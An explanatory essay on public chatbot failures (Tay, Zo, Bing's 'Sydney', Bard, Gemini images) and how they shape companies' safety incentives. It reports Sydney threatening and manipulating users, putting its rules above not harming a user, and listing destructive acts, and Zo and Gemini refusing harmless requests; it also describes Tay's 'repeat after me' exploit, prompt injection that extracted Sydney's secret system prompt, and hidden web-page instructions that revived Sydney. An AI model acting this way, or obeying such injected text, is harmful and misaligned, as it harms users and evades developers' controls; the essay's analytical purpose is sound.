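# Chatbot failures, public trust in AI, and companies' incentives to invest in safety

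## What counts as a chatbot failure, and how one could push a company towards safety

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in everyday language. Companies offer chatbots to answer questions, search the web, serve customers or keep people company. Since 2016, several have failed in public by insulting users, stating falsehoods and, according to lawsuits, contributing to deaths. Such failures embarrass the company and sometimes cost it a great deal of money. Whether they also make it more careful depends on who bears the losses and what it would take to prevent a repeat.

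### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

Modern chatbots generate their replies instead of choosing from prewritten ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer, the company that builds the system, makes one in stages. The developer first trains a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Then comes fine-tuning, further training that shapes how the model behaves. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers, or ask people to rate its answers and adjust it to make the kinds they like more likely. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, perhaps web access, and often a filter that blocks harmful messages to or from the model.

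When someone uses the product, the model also receives a system prompt and the conversation so far. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation and normally hides from the user. The model reads everything as one long text and continues it, so the reply to a user's tenth message depends on the previous nine. Most chatbots also choose among likely continuations partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer hundreds of times and then a bad one.

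That randomness makes testing hard. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical test before release contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. If every query has the same probability p of triggering a fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in a million replies, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, while ten million queries will produce it about ten times.

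In reality p varies a lot from query to query, and much of the risk comes from the few worst ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a large release. Their forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones real users will send.

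Tests often fail to predict how a chatbot will behave in real use. Each message adds to the text that the model continues, so after fifty messages that text may be unlike anything the testers tried. Some users also look for faults, and a hostile crowd will search for the query that goes most wrong and share it, rather than send a random sample. Bengio and colleagues add a newer problem, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

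### Four kinds of failure

The failures that reach the public fall roughly into four kinds:

- False statements, which people in the field call hallucinations when a model presents them as fact. Google's chatbot Bard got a fact wrong when Google first showed it off in February 2023.
- Hostile or erratic behaviour. Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney" threatened users that same month.
- Harmful advice or attachment. Families allege in lawsuits that companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing personal conversation, contributed to teenagers' deaths.
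- Offensive or illegal content. Microsoft's Tay praised Hitler on Twitter in 2016.

One reply can belong to more than one kind of failure. When a user asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered that the Holocaust "was made up", which is both false and offensive. The distinction still matters for incentives because the public learns about each kind differently. Anyone can see an offensive tweet within minutes, but emotional dependence builds up over months in private conversations, and outsiders may first hear of it from a lawsuit.

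### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and several messaging apps. Its research and Bing teams had designed the chatbot for "casual and playful conversation" with Americans aged 18 to 24, according to NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, which it said had 40 million users.

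Engineers first trained Tay, which predates today's large language models, on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, as IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) recounts. After release, it was meant to keep learning from its users and reuse what it learned in conversations with others, so one user's abuse could affect what Tay said to everyone. Most current chatbots keep the model fixed between updates, so a user's abuse mainly affects their own conversation.

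A few hours after Tay's launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to its account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. The simplest trick was to use a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay post whatever a user dictated. Tay also wrote replies that no one had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered, "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." According to IEEE Spectrum, Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about a hundred a minute, which was too many for anyone to read before they went out.

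Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* (2016) reported that Tay signed off shortly after midnight. Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March it apologised and said it would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, its staff accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The chatbot got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" at itself several times a second, visible to its more than 200,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down again.

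The attack Microsoft blamed was real, but it may not fully explain Tay's behavior. Quartz thought it unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much users had dictated. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that Tay made a crude remark about rape to the article's writer, who had done little more than tease the chatbot about pop singers. Microsoft had also foreseen part of the danger. Tay had prepared answers for some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), but it had none for the Holocaust.

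Protection against this sort of attack also existed. In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, Lauren Kunze, the head of the chatbot company Pandorabots, said that a human supervisor there had to approve anything a user taught a bot before the bot could use it with other people. Groups from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt the company's bot Mitsuku and failed. Kunze runs a competitor to Microsoft, so her account deserves some skepticism, but it suggests that Tay's failure was preventable.

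Microsoft tried again in December 2016 with a chatbot named Zo, this time starting on a single messaging app, Kik. *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (eWeek, 2016) reported that users had to request an invitation. When asked about Donald Trump, Zo replied, "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss". In *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot*, Vanian (2016) took this as a sign that Microsoft had taken precautions after Tay.

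The precautions were blunt and blocked harmless mentions of religion. Quartz's writer talked to Zo for more than a year, into July 2018. Zo responded with sympathy to "I get bullied sometimes", but refused to chat about religion when the message added "for being Muslim". It brushed off a mention of a song that had "played at my bar mitzvah" but accepted a mention of church on Sunday. If a user persisted, Zo ended the conversation with "im better than u bye". The blocking also did not always work. In July 2017, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was very violent. Microsoft softened some of the responses shortly after Quartz asked about them, and retired Zo in 2019.

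Microsoft's leaders have since described Tay as a turning point. Shepherd reported in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said at a book launch that the episode had "really influenced our design principles". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, called it "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI in an interview quoted by Mollman (2023) in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*. These are executives' accounts of their own company, and Scott was promoting the new Bing when he gave his. The change from Tay to Zo is firmer evidence. It shows that Microsoft fixed the fault that had embarrassed it but left Muslim and Jewish users to put up with the side effects.

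### When a precaution pays

A company gains from a precaution when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability of a failure without the precaution and p₁ the probability with it. L is the company's own loss if the failure happens, and C is what the precaution costs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 10% chance of a serious scandal this year and expects one to cost it $50 million. Extra testing and monitoring would lower the chance to 4%, reducing the expected loss by 0.06 × $50 million, or $3 million. On profit alone, the company should do the work only if it costs less than that.

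L leaves out harm that the company never pays for. Say that the same invented scandal would also do users $150 million of harm for which they get no compensation. The precaution now prevents 0.06 × $200 million, or $12 million, of expected loss in total. At a price of $4 million it is a bargain for society, and the company still turns it down. (Some of the loss may also land on the rest of the industry.)

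C is easy to underestimate because it includes launch delays and damage to the product as well as salaries. A delay can matter more than salaries when a rival is about to release something similar. Safety measures can also make the product worse. For example, Zo's blocked topics cost little to program but made it a worse companion.

Money already lost in a scandal doesn't enter the formula. A past failure changes the next decision only if managers raise their estimate of p₀ or L, or if it leaves the company with people and tools that make the next precaution cheaper or more effective. A company that regards its scandal as a freak event, or finds that it cost less than feared, has no new financial reason to spend more on safety.

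Companies can also take most precautions to a greater or lesser extent. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a business's cost per unit of output as a + b/n^β, where n is the amount of data used for safety training. Here a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training, b sets the size of the avoidable cost, and β sets how quickly more data reduces it. If β is one half, halving the avoidable cost takes four times the data, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original amount. At some point the next batch of data costs more than it saves, and a company that cares only about profit stops there. Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes.

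### Five channels from failure to incentive

The loss L reaches a company through five channels: customers, investors, courts, regulators and insurers, and staff.

Customers can leave if they notice the failure and have somewhere else to go. Often the customer is another business, a deployer, which offers the public a chatbot that runs on a developer's model. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In Tsoy's basic economic model, only the agencies suffer when this happens. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But because the two sides bargain over the fee, the developer collects only part of the benefit and may invest too little. Competition, however, pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. These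 results are theoretical, and Tsoy does not test them against real companies.

Investors can react within hours. Google lost $100 billion in market value after Bard's mistake, Mollman reported. The lesson for managers is less obvious. In Mollman's account, the fall strengthened the impression that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, and a company whose shareholders tell it that it is falling behind may well decide to hurry.

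Courts can make a company pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear, which moves L closer to the full cost. But fear of liability can also leave the company knowing less about how to prevent the next failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) draws on experience with cyberattack insurance, where policyholders and insurers sometimes call lawyers before safety engineers and bury an investigation's findings in case they become evidence of negligence.

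Regulators can fine a company, order changes or ban a product. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment in safety, but a strict one cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Insurers apply pressure more gradually, by turning a rare large loss into a regular premium. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects AI insurers to tie premiums to specific safety practices once they have criteria they can audit, as cyber insurers came to do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) sees considerable potential for this approach with the most advanced developers. It finds little evidence that the major ones are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor for the threat of damages to deter them. A start-up, however, may be judgment-proof.

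Staff can object to a launch, resign, or build the safety practices themselves. Scott said that Microsoft met less internal resistance than one might expect when it adopted technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because its staff had been practising since Tay and knew how to launch with confidence. But management decides how much influence staff have. Fortune (2023) reported in March that Microsoft had laid off its AI ethics and society team. It also cited a recording from late 2022 in which a Microsoft vice-president, John Montgomery, told employees that there was "very, very high" pressure from Nadella and Scott to get the newest models to customers quickly.

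## Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney", February 2023

Within months of that recording, Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The announcement came on 7 February 2023, and Microsoft began admitting people from a waiting list the same day. The chatbot searched the web, summarised what it found and discussed it with the user. It ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft would not yet name. Ten days after the announcement, the front page of the New York Times carried a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for a reporter and urged him to leave his wife.

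### Ten days in February

On 8 February a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to print its system prompt by using a prompt injection, a message worded so that the model treats it as a new instruction. The system prompt called the chatbot "Sydney", its codename during development. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) lists 38 rules from the prompt. They required Sydney's replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging" and barred it from disclosing its codename. The last rule described the others as "confidential and permanent". On 14 February Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the leaked text was genuine.

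Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, repeated the trick and posted the rules on Twitter on 9 February. Five days later he asked Bing what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweet and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It also wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

*AI #1* (Mowshowitz, 2023) collected this exchange and many others. When one user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, Bing insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and complained, "You have not been a good user." Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, filmed the chatbot threatening him and then deleting the threat. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) had brought the complaints to a business audience by midday on 14 February.

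Bing first complained to the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien about news coverage of its errors, then called him short, ugly and unathletic, and finally compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). According to the AP's own account, Bing also claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

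The conversation that made the front page took place on the evening of Tuesday, 14 February, and lasted two hours (Fortune, 2023). Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, first asked about the chatbot's name and rules, and the replies were cheerful. Then he mentioned the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own. It warned that "this is not the real me" and then wrote "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive".

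Roose asked what destructive acts this shadow self might enjoy. The chatbot wrote a list, which then disappeared and was replaced by an apology. When he asked again, this time as a pure hypothetical, it wrote a list that stayed on the screen and included deleting all the data on Bing's servers and manipulating users into doing illegal things. Later the chatbot declared that it was in love with him and that he was not happily married. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. It gave sensible advice about rakes, and then wrote, "I just want to love you".

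### What Microsoft had heard beforehand

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. According to the post, when threatened with being reported, the chatbot had replied "No one will listen to you or believe you" and "You are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they closely resembled what Roose and others saw in February.

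The news site Semafor found another forum user besides Gupta who thought the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative answering these posts did not seem to know what product they were about.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. If that is right, Microsoft had evidence of the fault, but the people deciding on the launch never saw it. Managers who don't see such evidence will underestimate the probability of a failure, however much they stand to lose from one.

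Microsoft had tested the product. *The new Bing*, Microsoft's April 2023 account, describes work with OpenAI from late summer 2022 in which experts deliberately tried to get harmful replies out of the model on its own. Others then did the same with the Bing chatbot, over many rounds, before the preview opened.

OpenAI reportedly thought this was not enough. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had suggested Microsoft move more slowly. OpenAI's team had warned that Bing would run on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without further training, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time. Some Microsoft employees, meanwhile, worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Retellings such as TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* are a little stronger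 than the original, in which Microsoft heard the advice and "went ahead". The sources were anonymous, and anyone at OpenAI had a reason to blame Microsoft.

A more serious allegation is that Microsoft bypassed a safety review it had agreed on with OpenAI. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to check new models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a New York Times article, carried by the NZ Herald in 2024, that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. As an example, he said he had heard that Microsoft ran its 2022 test in India without the board's approval. Microsoft disputed this when the article came out.

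Microsoft had said in 2023 that the companies set up the review process in 2021 and used it for GPT-4. That statement and Kokotajlo's account could both be true, since the companies could have reviewed the model before the worldwide launch but not before a small test. In March 2025 Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that the Indian test had used an early version of GPT-4 without the joint board's approval, and that nobody had told OpenAI's own directors. It is unclear which model answered Gupta, because Microsoft said only that the Indian chatbot was based on "earlier models".

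### Why the chatbot behaved this way

Microsoft blamed long conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post of 15 February, it wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. This fits Roose's two-hour conversation and the way a model continues the whole conversation so far. But it doesn't fit the threat to von Hagen, which came after he asked what Bing thought of him, or the *Avatar* argument, which grew out of a question about cinema listings. Long conversations seem to have made the problem worse, but they weren't necessary for it to occur.

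The explanation also suited Microsoft because it attributed the failures to unusual use. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the AP that it was "disingenuous" to suggest that the failures were just a matter of tone. He said that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic replies, and that it was bizarre that Microsoft had removed those guardrails.

The pseudonymous AI writer Gwern suggested a reason for the difference in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted. OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT partly on people's ratings. Gwern guessed that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 without this training, and that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues instead.

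A model that has only learned to imitate dialogues will continue whatever dialogue it is in, including a hostile one. One strange reply becomes part of the text, which makes an even stranger one the most likely continuation, and nothing in the model's training corrects this. Gwern pointed out that Sydney's replies were repetitive and escalated this way, while ChatGPT tended to recover. The timing was also consistent with Sydney not having been trained on ratings. It launched about ten weeks after ChatGPT, which is very little time to build a system for such training, though Gwern noted that Nadella had seen the model the summer before.

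Microsoft confirmed part of this guess in March 2023, when it said that Bing ran on GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal's report about missing training also supports the guess, but exactly what training Microsoft left out can still only be inferred.

Gwern also noticed that search results could make Bing more hostile, a problem no earlier chatbot had faced in public. Bing's model read search results along with the user's message, and by the second week those results included tweets and articles about Sydney's threats. A model that has just read about a hostile chatbot named Sydney, and has been instructed that it is Sydney, is more likely to write like that chatbot. The von Hagen exchange is good evidence that search played some part, because Bing found his tweet and responded to it. O'Brien's conversation also centered on press coverage of the chatbot.

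McGregor, writing for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, compared the chatbot to an improvising actor who follows the rule "Yes, and...", accepting whatever a partner invents and adding to it. When Roose asked the chatbot for a dark hidden self, it produced one.

The transcript supports this well. The disturbing material starts right after the question about Jung. When Roose asked for the names of the people who built it, the model came up with Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, and told stories about them. McGregor thinks even the deletions became part of the scene. A separate program apparently removed the worst replies and inserted a refusal, which the model treated as its own words, so it became more cautious for a while. Each further message from Roose weakened that effect.

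Role-play is a weaker explanation for the O'Brien and von Hagen cases, because neither had asked for a villain. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT produced fewer such scenes, even though plenty of its users tried similar tricks. But the explanations are compatible. Roose's prompts or the search results could have supplied a hostile role, weak fine-tuning could have made the model quick to adopt it, and a long conversation could have given the role time to develop. Role-play has the most direct evidence, because anyone can read the transcript. Fine-tuning matters more for judging Microsoft, because the company controlled it.

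### Five questions, then thirty

Microsoft had taken Tay offline within a day, but it left Bing's chatbot running and changed it in public. In an upbeat post on 15 February, it reported that users had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. It thanked people for testing the limits of the service, including in "a few 2 hour chat sessions". Microsoft said the odd replies took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into them. It was considering adding a tool for starting a conversation afresh.

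Two days later, on 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. It announced the limits in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new conversation, which cleared the accumulated text. The chatbot also began to refuse questions about its feelings or about Sydney, replying "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation".

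Microsoft defended the cap by saying that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports that a spokesperson also said 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Up to one in ten may therefore have reached 15 messages, the length at which Microsoft said the trouble began.

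The caps were crude but easy to impose, since Microsoft didn't have to retrain the model. Many users complained that the chatbot was now useless, and some said Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone using it for real research would keep losing the context of their conversation. Microsoft said many users had asked for longer chats, and it began loosening the caps after four days.

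| Date | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| Later in March | 10 | 120 |
| Eventually | 30 | 300 |

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* gives the date of the first increase, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) gives the dates of the next two. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported the rise to 10.

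Microsoft also gave users a switch with three settings for the chatbot's manner: "Precise" for short answers closer to search results, "Creative" for longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" in between. Some people still brought Sydney back by using the Creative setting or by hiding instructions in a web page that the chatbot would read. In February 2024 users found prompts that made the chatbot, by then called Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft replied that these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters. It removed the Creative setting that August.

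By April 2023, Microsoft was also testing the chatbot on simulated conversations, a less visible change that may have been more useful than the caps. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and a second chatbot used them to play the user. GPT-4 then labelled the harmful replies, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with people's. Microsoft could rerun the test whenever the product changed.

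### Could Microsoft have found the fault in the laboratory?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose after his two-hour conversation with the chatbot that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and that he was glad the discussion was happening in the open. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice-president, made the same case to NPR. He said the bad conversations were "literally a handful" among about a million testers, and that Microsoft had not expected people to talk to a search engine for hours about personal matters.

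This argument has some merit. Jones and colleagues' work on rare behaviours shows how easily a small test can miss a fault that a large number of users will find. The loop through the search results also depended on public release, because before the launch there were no articles about Sydney's threats for Bing to read.

Long conversations are different. If one in a hundred went badly wrong (an invented figure), testers who held 300 would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad case. At two hours each, those conversations would have taken 600 hours, or about two weeks' work for eight people, which Microsoft could easily have afforded. Microsoft didn't anticipate that someone might want to talk to Bing for two hours, although its experience with Tay's users in 2016 could have suggested this.

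The most obvious objection to Scott, which Mollman raised, is that an earlier version had apparently done the same thing to Gupta months before. Mowshowitz accepted that no hired team can match "the full power of the internet" but thought Microsoft could have tested far better than it did. By April, Microsoft was using simulated conversations in the laboratory to look for harmful replies, so it evidently believed that this method could find some of them.

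Narayanan told NPR, in a report that WHYY carried, that a company that tries to anticipate every kind of interaction may take so long that a competitor undercuts it, and that it is unclear where to draw the line. He still thought that Microsoft had not released the chatbot responsibly. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, later recommended more broadly that Microsoft and OpenAI test new products more cautiously in the laboratory before releasing them to the public. A company that did this alone would launch later.

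### What the launch earned Microsoft

Microsoft thought a delay would be expensive because it saw a rare chance to hurt Google. At the launch, it told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year in revenue. Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google responded hurriedly and made an embarrassing mistake of its own.

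Bing's share of searches hardly changed in the months after the chatbot launched. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that Bing had ended 2023 with 3.4% of searches worldwide, less than one percentage point more than at the launch, according to the analytics firm StatCounter. Bing did pass 100 million daily users in March 2023, which Windows Central credited in large part to the chatbot, but that figure covers all of Bing, and the chatbot was still in a limited preview. Search share is a better measure of whether Microsoft was taking business from Google.

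Sydney probably had little to do with that disappointment. Billions of people were in the habit of using Google, and those who wanted a chatbot could use ChatGPT. The complaints Microsoft acted on in late February came from users who wanted longer conversations.

Investors don't seem to have punished Microsoft for long either. Its shares rose more than 50% in 2023. Enthusiasm for AI in general explains much of that rise, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought of Bing, but any lasting penalty for Sydney was too small to notice in the share price.

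In terms of the earlier formula, Microsoft had learned that L, its own loss from a frightening chatbot, was small, while C would have included giving Google time to catch up. This gave Microsoft reason to take inexpensive precautions, such as turn limits and simulated tests, without postponing the next launch. Consistent with this, on 4 May 2023 Microsoft (2023) called getting the new Bing into preview and learning from real-world testing "critical to our success".

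The success did not last in the consumer market. In September 2026, Kahan (2026) reported in *מיקרוסופט מרימה ידיים* ("Microsoft Gives Up") that Microsoft would fold the consumer version of Copilot into its business product. Microsoft had tried to compete with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini by offering Copilot as a personal assistant, and was going back to Word, Excel and the workplace.

### Did the embarrassment help?

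AI safety researchers disagreed in February 2023 about whether Sydney was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers did not intend. Evan Hubinger collected the worst examples of its behavior on the forum LessWrong under the title "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". John Wentworth, another researcher there, thought the label was probably a mistake. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted, Wentworth argued that a model that outputs "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" need not be planning anything, because what it writes about itself may be unrelated to what it computes. Wentworth thought a better example of misalignment would be a reply that led someone to take their own life. Families later made similar allegations about other companies' chatbots.

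The disagreement matters for incentives because, if the threats were mostly theatre, a company can suppress them and leave the underlying model as unpredictable as before. Microsoft's first measures, which shortened conversations and stopped the chatbot from discussing its feelings, came close to this. Both made the system look calmer without giving anyone better control over the model.

Others cared less about why Sydney had failed than about the attention it drew. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that Sydney was "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". Mowshowitz observed that many people who had not worried about AI before were now alarmed. In July 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell used Roose's conversation with Sydney in testimony to the US Senate to argue for stronger regulation. On this view the scandal was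 a warning that did little harm, and its value depended on how governments and the public responded, regardless of what Microsoft did.

There were good reasons to doubt that bad publicity alone would change companies. Mowshowitz noted that developers worked hardest to stop chatbots from making racist remarks, because those were the surest to produce hostile articles and end careers. Bad publicity gives companies a reason to prevent whatever causes it, which may have little to do with what is most dangerous. Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant whom Semafor quoted, wrote that it was "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make great financial sacrifices that the law does not require.

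Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, worried about the effect on competitors. In a newsletter that Mollman quoted, he was astonished that Microsoft might have known about Sydney's behaviour in November and pressed on, "forcing Google to abandon their own caution". Rivals that see a company survive such a scandal learn that they can rush too. Semafor asked only that companies disclose how they had built and tested a chatbot, not that they withdraw it whenever it misbehaved. Microsoft had not initially revealed the test in India.

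Microsoft's actions in the following months mostly support the doubters. It fixed the visible fault quickly, built a better test for harmful conversations, and loosened its most restrictive measure as soon as users complained.

The later reporting on India has shifted attention from the chatbot's threats to the safety review that Microsoft skipped. According to Hagey's 2025 account, the unapproved test contributed to the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

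## Google: the Bard advertisement, Gemini's images and AI Overviews, 2023–2024

Google already had a chatbot when Microsoft was preparing to put one into Bing, but had decided not to release it to the public. The chatbot ran on a model called LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Once Google started releasing such products, it had three embarrassing public failures in about fifteen months. Two of them coincided with large falls in the value of its parent company, Alphabet, but the third was the most likely to hurt someone.

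### Why Google held LaMDA back

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether the chatbot's popularity was a "missed opportunity" for Google. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, replied that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from giving wrong information and so moved "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes the exchange from a CNBC report. Chief executive Sundar Pichai gave the same reason, according to Gizmodo.

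In terms of the earlier formula, Google expected a large loss L from a failure because people rely on its search engine for facts. The precaution was to wait, and its cost C was low while no rival offered the public anything similar. ChatGPT raised C because each month of delay now let a competitor win more users, while L stayed roughly the same. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

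Before opening Bard to the public, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg reported these comments in an investigation based on accounts from 18 current and former workers and screenshots of internal messages, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

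In February an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. About 7,000 colleagues viewed the message and many agreed, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. Others at Google thought the safety checks worked well and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Complaints like these can't show how often Bard gave dangerous answers. The most serious allegation, which Finimize repeats from Bloomberg's report, is that Google "overruled a risk evaluation" from an internal safety team that had said Bard was not ready for general use. If Bloomberg's account is right, Google's managers received the warning and launched Bard anyway, whereas at Microsoft the complaints from India about Sydney apparently never reached the people who decided on the launch.

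### The Bard advertisement

Bard made its first public mistake in an advertisement, before the public could use it. It said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. As The Conversation pointed out, the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such pictures. That was in 2004, 17 years before the James Webb telescope went into space.

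The error became news on 8 February 2023, the day after Microsoft presented its new Bing. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that investors traded nearly three times as many shares as usual.

Google gave no technical cause for the mistake. According to ForkLog, a spokesperson said it showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process" and that Google would combine outside feedback with its own tests. The answer was an ordinary hallucination, a type of error that no developer knew how to eliminate. But Google had chosen this answer for an advertisement and could have checked it first.

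Google opened Bard to the public about six weeks after the error, having tested it in the meantime. During those weeks, according to Bloomberg, the safety team advised against the launch and was overruled. So Google did not wait until its own staff thought the answers were good enough, even after a $100 billion fall in its parent company's market value that the press blamed largely on a wrong answer.

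### Gemini's images

By February 2024 Google had renamed Bard "Gemini" and given it an image generator. Users soon noticed that it drew historical people with the wrong ethnicity. Requests for German soldiers of 1943, for instance, produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

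A day later Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature so that a general request, such as one for football players, would produce people of several ethnicities, but the tuning didn't make an exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should of course get that.

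Microsoft had made a similar mistake with Zo, which refused to discuss anything that mentioned Islam or Judaism. Both companies had taken a precaution against a known embarrassment and applied it too widely. Raghavan's post lists what Google had guarded against: violent or sexually explicit pictures, depictions of real people, and results showing people of just one ethnicity. The list does not include historical accuracy, and everything on it was a problem for which earlier image generators had been criticized.

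The fault was also easy to find. Jones and colleagues warn that small tests can miss failures that occur once in many thousands of queries, but this one appeared in response to simple requests for well-known kinds of people. A few testers requesting images of historical subjects for an afternoon would very likely have seen it.

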